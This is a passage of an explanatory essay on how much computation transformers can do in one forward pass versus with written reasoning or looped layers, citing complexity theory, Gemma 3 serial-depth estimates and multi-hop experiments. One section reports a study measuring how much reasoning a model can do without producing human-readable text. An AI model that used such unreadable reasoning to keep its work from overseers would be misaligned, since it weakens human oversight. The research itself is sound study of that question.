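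Other conjectures have turned out to be false. The two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been 97% confident that P and NP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that the refutation lowered his confidence to 95%, and the proof about VP and VNP then raised it to 96%. Neither result is directly about shuffles, but they show that a conjecture's popularity is an imperfect guide to whether it is true.

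### How many layers a given length needs

With the pairing method, a transformer can handle longer lists if its depth grows slowly with their length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves this for all regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. Tracking five cards is an example, with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. In any such machine, each symbol changes the state by a fixed rule, and two successive rules can be combined into one, just as two shuffles can.

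For strings of length n, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A list of 1,024 shuffles therefore needs at most 45 layers. For deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph of n points, the number is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉. Read in the other direction, the formulas give the lengths that a network of fixed depth can certainly handle with suitable weights:

| Layers | Length of string, for any regular language | Points in a graph |
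|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 48 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 2.1 billion |

The paper's introduction gives string lengths of 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 layers, but these figures omit the rounding in the paper's formula.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* calls the limits at 80 layers "practically unbounded". This is reasonable for strings but misleading for graphs, where the text would become impossibly long well before the network ran out of layers. Every two layers double the length of path the network can detect. One layer checks, for every three points i, k and j, whether there is a short path from i to k and another from k to j. The next checks whether this was true for any k. The network needs one token for each pair of points and another for each group of three, which comes to about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion points.

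Adding width helps much less than adding depth. The paper proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows as fast as any fixed power of n. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the width needed to handle long lists of shuffles grows faster than any fixed power of n. The transformer also stays within TC0 if it can write out a number of steps proportional to log n.

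These theorems are about which weights exist, so the paper also tested which weights training finds. It trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles of five objects, using only the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. After each shuffle in a list, the network had to give the combined result of all the shuffles so far. Each design's score was the furthest position at which its best training run was still at least 95% accurate.

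One set of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The relation between the number of layers d and the score n was close to

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so about five more layers doubled the length that a network could handle. On this line, six layers reach about 23 shuffles and 24 layers reach about 310. The other set had six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. Here doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of more than 10^14 to match the 24-layer one.

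The fitted lines are based on only seven depths and four widths, so extrapolating them this far is only illustrative. But the trained networks did much better than the theorem guarantees. With 24 layers, the formula guarantees only 16 shuffles, compared with about 310 on the fitted line, although the formula is for perfect accuracy. The table therefore shows lengths that a network can certainly reach, and a network of the same depth may be able to handle much longer ones.

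### What blank tokens add

Another way to give a transformer more computation is padding, which means adding blank tokens to the end of the input. The blanks contain no information, but the network processes them like any other tokens and can use their positions as working space. Without them, attention compares about n² pairs of tokens in each layer for an input of n tokens, and some problems in TC0 appear to need more parallel work than that.

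Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that padding fills this gap completely. If the number of blanks can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Their proof writes each problem as a logical formula about positions in the text. If the formula mentions three positions at a time, the network uses n³ blanks, one for each way of choosing the three, which is a billion blanks for a text of 1,000 tokens. Each layer works out one more level of the formula for all these choices at once. Attempts to make padding useful in practice have had mixed results, according to Merrill and Sabharwal.

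Padding lets the network do more work in parallel but adds no sequential steps. To get beyond TC0, the network also needs more depth, for example by repeating some layers about log n times. If the conjecture about NC1 is false, and TC0 and NC1 are the same, the theorem implies that some fixed-depth transformer with enough blanks could combine lists of shuffles of any length.

Merrill and Sabharwal used a simplified kind of attention that considers only the tokens with the highest score, so their result might not have applied to real transformers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proved that the result also holds for standard attention, if the design can vary with the length of the text in a simple, computable way. It also found that, with enough padding, the problems a transformer can solve depend on its depth and on whether its precision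 grows with the length of the text. Once precision grows with the logarithm of that length, more precision or width doesn't let the transformer solve any more problems. With fixed precision, padded transformers of fixed depth can solve only the problems in AC0, however wide they are.

### The serial depth of Gemma 3

None of these theorems gives the depth of a particular model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure it. They wanted to know how much reasoning a language model could do without writing anything a person could read.

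Counting layers isn't a precise enough measure of sequential computation, because one layer can contain many operations that run one after another. Serial depth instead counts basic steps, each of which either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number. A network's serial depth is the smallest number of consecutive steps in which a circuit of reasonable size could compute the same function. The size limit excludes a giant table that lists the right answer for every possible input.

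Their example is a fully connected network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. In the second, each unit does four multiplications at once (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies ReLU (one step). The output unit does the same without the ReLU, so it takes three steps. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

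Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 family of language models and wrote a program to do it automatically. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the last two columns are for the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Formula | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
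| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Although the number of layers is fixed, the depth grows slightly with the length of the text because each step here can combine only two numbers. A majority gate in TC0 can take any number of inputs at once. For the largest model, doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to more than 11,000, but in a recurrent network the serial depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

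All these figures are upper bounds, because each is the depth of one circuit that performs the computation, and a shallower one may exist. The program's figures are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some shortcuts, such as including a bias in the same sum as the weighted inputs.

The 11,662 steps that Gemma 3 27B takes before it writes a word are basic steps of computation, not steps of reasoning. The model has 62 layers, so there are almost 190 basic steps per layer, and many of them go into adding up long lists of numbers. Adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 steps, for example. The fact that 1,023 is less than 11,662 therefore doesn't show that the model could combine 1,024 shuffles from left to right. By the pairing method, though, 62 layers are enough for 16,384 shuffles if the weights are right.

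### How much the limit matters

TC0 is defined by what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, but real models have a maximum text length, for which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives the example of 256,000 tokens. A network with 77 layers could track the five cards through a text of that length, and large transformers already have more layers. The theoretical limit is therefore not much of an obstacle in practice for problems that can be solved in pairs.

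Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. One is computing the output of an arbitrary circuit described in the input, where each gate may depend on the one before. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* points out that if another widely believed conjecture is true, even a depth that grows with log n isn't enough. The depth would then have to grow faster than any fixed power of log n, and a network with 96 layers could run out of depth on much shorter inputs. This is a better example for critics than the shuffles, although it still doesn't show at what input length a particular model would fail.

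These theorems count a network as failing if it gets a single input wrong, though a user might be happy with 99% accuracy. For shuffles, the limit extends to random inputs: if no TC0 circuits can combine every list, none can keep up even two-thirds accuracy on random lists as they get longer. This is because any list can be disguised by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbours, adding one more random shuffle at the end, and then merging each original shuffle with the pieces next to it. The new list looks completely random, but undoing the last random shuffle in its result gives the answer to the old one. If a circuit were right on two-thirds of random lists, a slightly deeper one could therefore solve a hard list by trying many disguised copies and taking a majority vote.

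Ordinary questions are often easier than shuffles, even when they involve keeping track of something. If a long story describes Ann moving around the house, a reader needs only the last sentence that mentions her entering a room to know where she is. Attention can look up that sentence without following her earlier moves. Shuffles are hard because every shuffle affects the final order.

People can't do long serial work at a glance either. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so half a second leaves time for perhaps a hundred responses in a row. Nobody could look at a page of 1,024 shuffles and see the final order of the cards. A person would go through the list one shuffle at a time and might keep track on paper. The fair comparison is with a model that can also take more time, because a single forward pass has the same number of layers however long the list is.

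## How much does one pass achieve, and what does writing out steps add?

Ordinary questions can depend on steps that must happen in order. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it takes two fact lookups, or hops. The first leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. A model that writes out its reasoning can write Lennon's name and then look up his spouse, but a model that must answer immediately has to make both hops in one pass through its layers.

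### Facts in the wrong layer

Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores each fact mainly in a few neighbouring blocks. If the link from "Imagine" to Lennon is in block 20 and the link from Lennon to Ono is in block 10, the network finds Lennon too late to use block 10. Facts scattered at random would be in a usable order about half the time, so if this were the only problem, a model should still correctly answer at least half of the questions that combine two facts in this way.

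Balesni and colleagues checked this with invented facts, so that no answer could come from a model's original training. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer. On the other 243, the models could recall each fact separately and combined them well when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

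Chance here is far below half, so the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in the layers above, but that didn't help. Models did combine two facts without writing out any steps when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when one was already familiar from the original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. So the models had enough layers for two hops, and the failures came from how they had learned the new facts.

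### The price of each extra hop

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on text about an invented world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The text contained every individual fact, plus a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used other questions of the same kind.

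Every question started from one of 100 people, so there were 100 × 20 × 20 possible two-hop questions, and each further hop multiplied the number by 20. Yao and colleagues increased the number of training questions until accuracy passed 80%:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
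| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% |

With half as much data, the models got only 4.9% of three-hop and 6.3% of four-hop questions right. Each hop multiplied the data needed by about ten, which Yao and colleagues describe as exponential growth. This estimate is rough because it rests on three points, and two hops may need less than 20,000, the smallest number they tried. The totals also understate how much the models generalised, because the share of questions they had to see halved with each hop.

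The models needed so much training data because relations can be combined in so many ways. When all the four-hop questions shared the same first relation and the same second relation, 20,000 questions were enough. Teaching the models two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones also reduced the number of four-hop questions they needed, from 2 million to 100,000.

To find out how a trained model did it, Yao and colleagues replaced its internal numbers at one layer with those from a question that differed in only one person along the chain. Changing the first person mattered most in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later people mattered higher up. The model was making its hops one after another as the data rose through the layers, so with this method more hops take more layers. They also proved a lower limit on the number of layers L for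 k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used for each number, d is the width, and H is the number of attention heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person the question starts from, and it applies to the worst possible set of relations.

For a given width, this limit grows in proportion to the number of hops, but very slowly. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the theorem doesn't require a second layer until a question has more than about 1.2 million hops. If the set of people is fixed, a transformer with suitable weights can combine relations in pairs, as it can shuffles, so the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. The linear growth in trained models comes from the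 method that training found, and methods that need fewer layers exist, at least in theory.

Ordinary text seems to provide much less practice than this invented world. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models on at least a trillion tokens of web text each, then gave them a two-hop puzzle of seven sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, three say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the last is a question about the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. Almost every model scored within five points of that, although all could find a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage. Training one of those transformers cost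 about $100,000, which is very little by commercial standards, so this is weak evidence about the largest models.

### What large models can answer at once

Commercial models do better, and they have improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested them on facts they had learned in training. One two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose position in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Pushkin died (37, so Nebraska, so goldenrod). Such odd combinations are unlikely to appear in training text, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

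| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Filler is meaningless text between the question and the answer, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt began each answer for the model and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model still sometimes reasoned in text that the service didn't return, which would make its scores too high.

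Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly. If every hop succeeded equally often and independently, that would mean 77% per hop and 46% on three-hop questions, but the model scored 34%. The same calculation for Opus 4 predicts 17% on three-hop questions, and it scored 7%. We would expect these shortfalls if the models were running short of layers, although the three-hop questions also draw on different facts.

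Another of Greenblatt's tests is evidence against that explanation. When the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Its layers can therefore do four lookups if it only has to match text. Recalling facts from the weights must either take more layers or fail more often. How well known the facts are also matters, since Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt chose better-known ones.

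In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written steps, and proposed two test questions. The easier one is to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right all 128 times. A network can look up these two facts in parallel, so the question needs only one round of lookups and an addition. The harder one is to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (82, so lead). Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times.

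Filler such as counting to 300 helps because, like padding with blank tokens, it adds room for parallel work. It doesn't add consecutive steps, so if filler turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model already had enough layers for that question and lacked something else.

Filler can help with mathematics as well as with chains of facts. An earlier post by Greenblatt, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports that filler raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51% on 907 mostly easy competition math problems. Rows of dots, dummy Latin text and repeating the problem five times all worked about as well as numbers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 showed no measurable gain on a set of arithmetic problems. On the same set, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 32% with filler but rose to 68% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times. Nobody has a good explanation for why models differ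 so much.

### Three minutes of human work

A score of 60% depends on how hard the questions are. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) put many tests on one scale by how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and used prompts and output limits to stop the models from writing out reasoning before answering. They already had human times for some questions, measured others in small trials, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the rest.

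They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of a right answer = σ(a − b log t)

where t is the human time, σ is the sigmoid function, and a and b are the numbers that fit best. The model's time horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes 50%, which happens when log t = a/b. For GPT-5.5 it is about three minutes.

The horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. As a check on the human times, Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest tokens of written reasoning that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, needed to solve it. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reaches about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time is 437 days. The similar doubling time is reassuring because the second scale doesn't use Claude's estimates.

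Three minutes is a measure of difficulty, though, and doesn't correspond to three minutes' worth of consecutive steps. A person adds a column of numbers one at a time, while a network can add them in parallel. Some of the questions also test recall, so a model may remember what a person has to work out. Even so, a model that answers immediately can do far more than a person can at a glance.

Models allowed to write out their reasoning have improved about twice as fast as models limited to one pass. Ward and colleagues compare their one-pass trend with an earlier trend for software tasks, where the horizon doubled every 182 days. The trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning. The factor of two is approximate because the two studies used different tasks.

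### Back to the first layer

Every token that a model writes goes back in at the first layer. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer can therefore send a result through up to 96 × 1,001 = 96,096 layers in a row. In the question about "Imagine", once the model has written "John Lennon", the second lookup starts at the first layer, so it no longer matters which layer holds which fact.

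The five-card problem also becomes easy if the model writes down the order of the cards after each shuffle, because each new order depends only on the previous order and the next shuffle. With 120 possible orders and two kinds of shuffle, a table of 240 entries covers every step, however many shuffles there are.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth with T written steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve. The model writes the output of one gate at each step and uses attention to look up the next gate's inputs in the text so far. Evaluating a long circuit seems to have no parallel shortcut, but the model doesn't need one because it can work through the gates in order.

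In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much different numbers of steps add. Their main result is that transformers that write out a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial number of steps is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³.

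A computer can carry out each forward pass in polynomial time, so it can also carry out a polynomial number of them. A transformer limited to that many passes therefore can't solve anything outside P. The rest of the proof shows that the transformer can solve every problem in P, because it can imitate a Turing machine, a simplified computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and whether it moved left or right.

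The transformer doesn't store the tape, so it has to work out what the machine would read next. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* describes how. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The transformer adds up the moves (1 + 1 − 1) to find that the machine is now at cell 1. Attention then finds the last step taken at cell 1, which was the second, and copies the B from that token.

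The theorem assumes a slightly idealised transformer. It spreads attention evenly over the highest-scoring tokens, each position can attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and the step that rescales the numbers between layers is a little more flexible than usual. Its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
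|---|---|
| none, or about log n | only problems in TC0 |
| about n | every regular language, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | anything that a computer can solve |

In the last row, the transformer imitates a Turing machine for as long as the machine runs. Earlier proofs assumed unlimited precision, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* lists a 2026 proof for standard attention in which the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. However, the text in that proof grows exponentially with the number of steps the machine takes, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026). No amount of text or precision of this kind lets a transformer solve problems that no computer can solve, such as telling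 for every program whether it will ever stop.

Brösamle and Eckstein's own theorem is closer to real models. It uses standard attention and coarse rounding, and lets the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the machine's running time. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of around 10^38 tokens.

Real models run out of room for text long before that. One remedy is for the model to write a summary from time to time. The surrounding program then discards everything else, and the model continues from the summary. This way, the text only has to be as long as the computation's working memory, however many steps the computation takes. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic trial and error. The models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept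 the whole text failed beyond a certain length.

All these theorems are about which weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical.

### Where the gains appear

If written steps help by adding depth, they should help most with questions that take several dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested this on three openly available models with 7, 8 and 32 billion weights. It compared how the models did when they had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens, and when they could write up to 2,048 tokens.

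| Test | Content | Change with written steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school word problems | +54 to +68 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge | science questions | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | −29, +9 and +23 |

On longer word problems, the largest model's accuracy fell sharply when it answered directly but barely fell when it wrote out steps. On problems that take two or three calculations, it got 54% right answering directly and 95% with written steps. On those that take four to six, it got 18% and 92%.

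This is a useful result for a study that cost under $5 in rented computing, and the mathematics part holds up well. Kurtulush repeated the test with new names and numbers in the word problems, and the gains stayed between 60 and 65 points, so memorized answers don't explain them. Lack of space doesn't explain the failures of direct answers either, because direct answers to the science questions scored 82% to 95% within the same 32 tokens.

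The near-zero gains on knowledge tests are much harder to interpret. A model that already gets 95% right has little room to improve, and all three models had probably seen some of these questions in training. Kurtulush acknowledges both problems. Many of the questions may need only one lookup, but the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from the models having memorized the answers.

The theoretical labels are the weakest part of the study. Kurtulush assigns the mathematics tests to the hardest problems in P and the knowledge tests to TC0, but these classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a school problem with eight steps has a fixed size. The theorem that inspired the study applies to these models only for prompts of more than 10^(10^34) tokens. Another language model also classified individual questions by the kind of computation they need. Its agreement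 with Kurtulush's labels was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the target was 0.7.

The programming results also seem to contain an error. The largest model's direct answers score 62% overall, but the paper's breakdown of the same answers by depth averages only about 16%. The breakdowns for the two mathematics tests match their overall scores.

Even the mathematics has another weakness, because a model that writes 2,048 tokens does far more computation than one that writes 32, and the extra computation might help whether or not the steps depend on each other. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects by comparing one long chain of thought with many short, independent ones followed by a vote. The model had to identify which of two points was connected to a starting point. The simplest version has two separate paths of length L,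 with the labels scrambled. A method that looks up one point's neighbours at a time always succeeds with L − 1 lookups, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer it is right exactly half the time.

Their experiments followed this pattern. Reasoning models needed chains of a minimum length, and voting among many shorter chains didn't help. On a more complicated kind of graph, making each chain slightly shorter meant that many more chains were needed to compensate. So for problems like this, the steps have to build on each other, and dividing the same total computation among many short chains is no substitute.

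### Whose loop is it?

A critic can accept all of this and still make the old complaint that feedforward networks are not enough, because the network became powerful only when somebody added recurrence by having it write out steps. The network itself is still feedforward. The loop belongs to the program around it, and without that program every limit on a single pass returns. Merrill and Sabharwal similarly trace the limits of a single pass to the lack of recurrent connections, and describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state".

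The program that runs the network repeatedly contributes almost nothing to the answer, and it would do the same if the network were writing a recipe or a poem. The weights determine which steps to write and which earlier results to look up. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof also works without the external memory that one earlier proof relied on. A recurrent network also needs something to apply its weights repeatedly, and people don't credit that code with what the network computes.

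This reply is convincing for plain text generation but less so as the program does more. A program that discards old text and restarts from a summary is managing the model's memory, even if the model decides what the summary contains. A calculator or search engine supplies results that the weights didn't produce, so it would be strange to credit the network with them.

The plain case matters most for the argument about design. In that case, the loop that removes the limits of a single pass adds no units, connections or weights. The critic is right that a loop is needed, but that is no reason to replace the feedforward network inside it.

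## Does passing data through the same layers repeatedly remove the limit?

A model that writes out its steps sends each result back to the first layer as a single token. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends back the whole list of numbers at every position, and can repeat this several times before it writes anything. Looping is the obvious remedy if text can't carry enough information about intermediate results.

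### The same weights on every pass

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of the field, give the basic design in three equations:

h₀ = P(x)

h(r+1) = F(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

output = G(h(R))

P turns the text x into a list of numbers for each token. F is the group of layers that repeats, with the same weights on every pass, and R is the number of passes. G turns the final lists into probabilities for the next token. If F has L layers, the data goes through L × R layers in total, but the model stores weights for only L.

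The Universal Transformer of 2018 repeated a single layer. Huginn, a research model from 2025 with 3.5 billion weights, has two layers at the start, four that repeat, and two at the end. With 32 passes through the repeated layers, the data goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight. Every pass also receives the first two layers' output, so that information about the question isn't lost as the numbers change. Ouro, also from 2025, repeats its entire stack. Its version with 2.6 billion weights runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

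Reusing layers means there are fewer weights to store, but it doesn't save time. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once, and each pass needs its own record of the earlier tokens for attention to use.

Looping removes the limit on depth only if the number of passes, R, can grow with the size of the problem. Growth proportional to log n is enough for shuffles and connectedness. If R is fixed, a looped transformer is a fixed-depth transformer in which some layers have identical weights. Ouro makes four passes, so it is still in TC0, like any other 192-layer transformer.

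Looping gives a model more computation but no more memory. The lists of numbers it works on stay the same length however many passes it makes, whereas each written step adds text it can look back at. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) designed a looped transformer that reproduces m written steps in m passes, but Le and colleagues point out that it also needs m extra token positions, a wider state and more attention heads.

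### When to stop

The Universal Transformer can use a different number of passes for each token. After each pass, a small trained function outputs a halting probability for the token, and the token stops changing once its probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, a token with halting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 stops after two passes, while one with 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 stops after four. Training also penalises extra passes, because otherwise nothing in training would favour stopping early.

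Huginn has no trained function for deciding how many passes to run. The user either sets the number or has processing stop for each token when two consecutive passes give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. Ouro has a trained exit gate that selects which pass supplies the output, but the publicly released code runs all four passes before using the gate, so selecting an earlier pass saves no computation.

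### Backpropagation through a loop

To train a looped network, backpropagation treats the passes as separate layers, works out how much each weight contributed to the error on each pass, and adds up the contributions. For example, a network with a single weight w might start with a number h₀ and multiply the current result by w on every pass. After three passes the result is w³h₀. Its derivative with respect to w is 3w²h₀, and each pass contributes w²h₀.

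Repeated passes make training harder because the gradient has to travel back through every later pass to reach an early one. If each pass multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only 4% is left after 30 passes, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 17-fold. Storing the results of every pass also takes a lot of memory. Huginn's training avoids both problems by sending gradients back through at most the last eight passes. It also varies the number of passes at random so that the model doesn't depend on one number.

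Designers must also choose where to measure the error. Huginn's training measures it only on the last pass. Ouro's measures it on all four and weights each by the probability of stopping there, because the answer may come from any of them. The choice can matter a lot. Le and colleagues describe an experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it text to imitate. When the rewards were used to adjust Ouro's predictions on every pass, not just the last, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 86.0%.

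### Small networks that solve hard puzzles

The most striking results from looping come from networks far smaller than any chatbot. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), both from 2025, keep two lists of numbers, a fast state z_L and a slow state z_H. They repeat two updates:

z_L ← L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← H(z_H + z_L)

Here x is the puzzle. The fast state is updated several times for each update of the slow one. HRM uses separate four-layer networks for L and H and has 27 million weights. TRM uses one two-layer network for both and has 7 million. TRM makes six fast updates and one slow update, and does this three times, so one round takes the data through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers. The next round starts from the final states of the previous one.

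Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained both designs and compared them with a network without loops and with a looped design of their own. Theirs has 13.6 million weights and runs for up to 16 rounds of 48 layers, or 768 layers in all. These are the percentages of unseen puzzles that each solved completely:

| Puzzle | No loops | HRM | TRM | New design |
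|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Mazes on a 30-by-30 grid | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Missing operators, results up to 101 | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| Missing operators, results from 102 to 201 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 66.1 |

In the missing-operator puzzles, the network has to fill in the signs in equations such as (3 ? 4) ? 2 = 14. All the training puzzles had results of 101 or less, so puzzles with larger results test whether the network learned a method that works beyond that range.

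Loops greatly improve performance on Sudoku and mazes, but on the Game of Life, HRM and TRM did no better than the network without loops. This is puzzling because the game applies one simple rule to a grid of cells again and again, which should suit a looped network well. Evidently, training doesn't always teach a network to use its loop well. Each of these networks also solves only the kind of puzzle it was trained on, so the results are better evidence about search than about general intelligence.

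### Twelve layers twice, or 24 layers once

Saunshi and colleagues made the cleanest comparison for language models, and Le and colleagues report the results. They compared a model that ran 12 layers twice with one that ran 24 different layers once, both trained on 250 billion tokens.

| | 12 layers, run twice | 24 different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems (higher is better) | 34.3 | 29.3 |
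| Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.90 | 7.40 |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 7.90 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.9 equally likely tokens. So the looped model was worse at predicting text in general but better at word problems, with half as many layers to store.

A plausible explanation is that predicting ordinary text depends heavily on stored facts, and looping adds no room for them. In other experiments, the amount a model could memorise barely changed with looping when the number of weights stayed the same. Word problems depend more on applying the same few operations repeatedly, and sharing weights may give training an inductive bias towards operations that work at any stage.

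This comparison doesn't test the objection about depth, though, because the data goes through 24 layers in both models. It shows that repeated layers can replace distinct layers for some purposes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the designer holds fixed. In experiments published in September 2026, researchers ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, then adjusted its width and other parts so that computation, total weights and attention memory roughly matched those of an ordinary model. They estimated that the looped model needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well, which is a useful improvement but not a new kind of intelligence.

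### Longer paths than any in training

A better test of depth is whether a looped network can solve longer problems than it saw in training by taking more passes. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a path joins two points. In training, the paths had one to five connections, or hops, and the networks made five to eight passes. Attention was limited to directly connected points, so information could travel at most one hop per pass.

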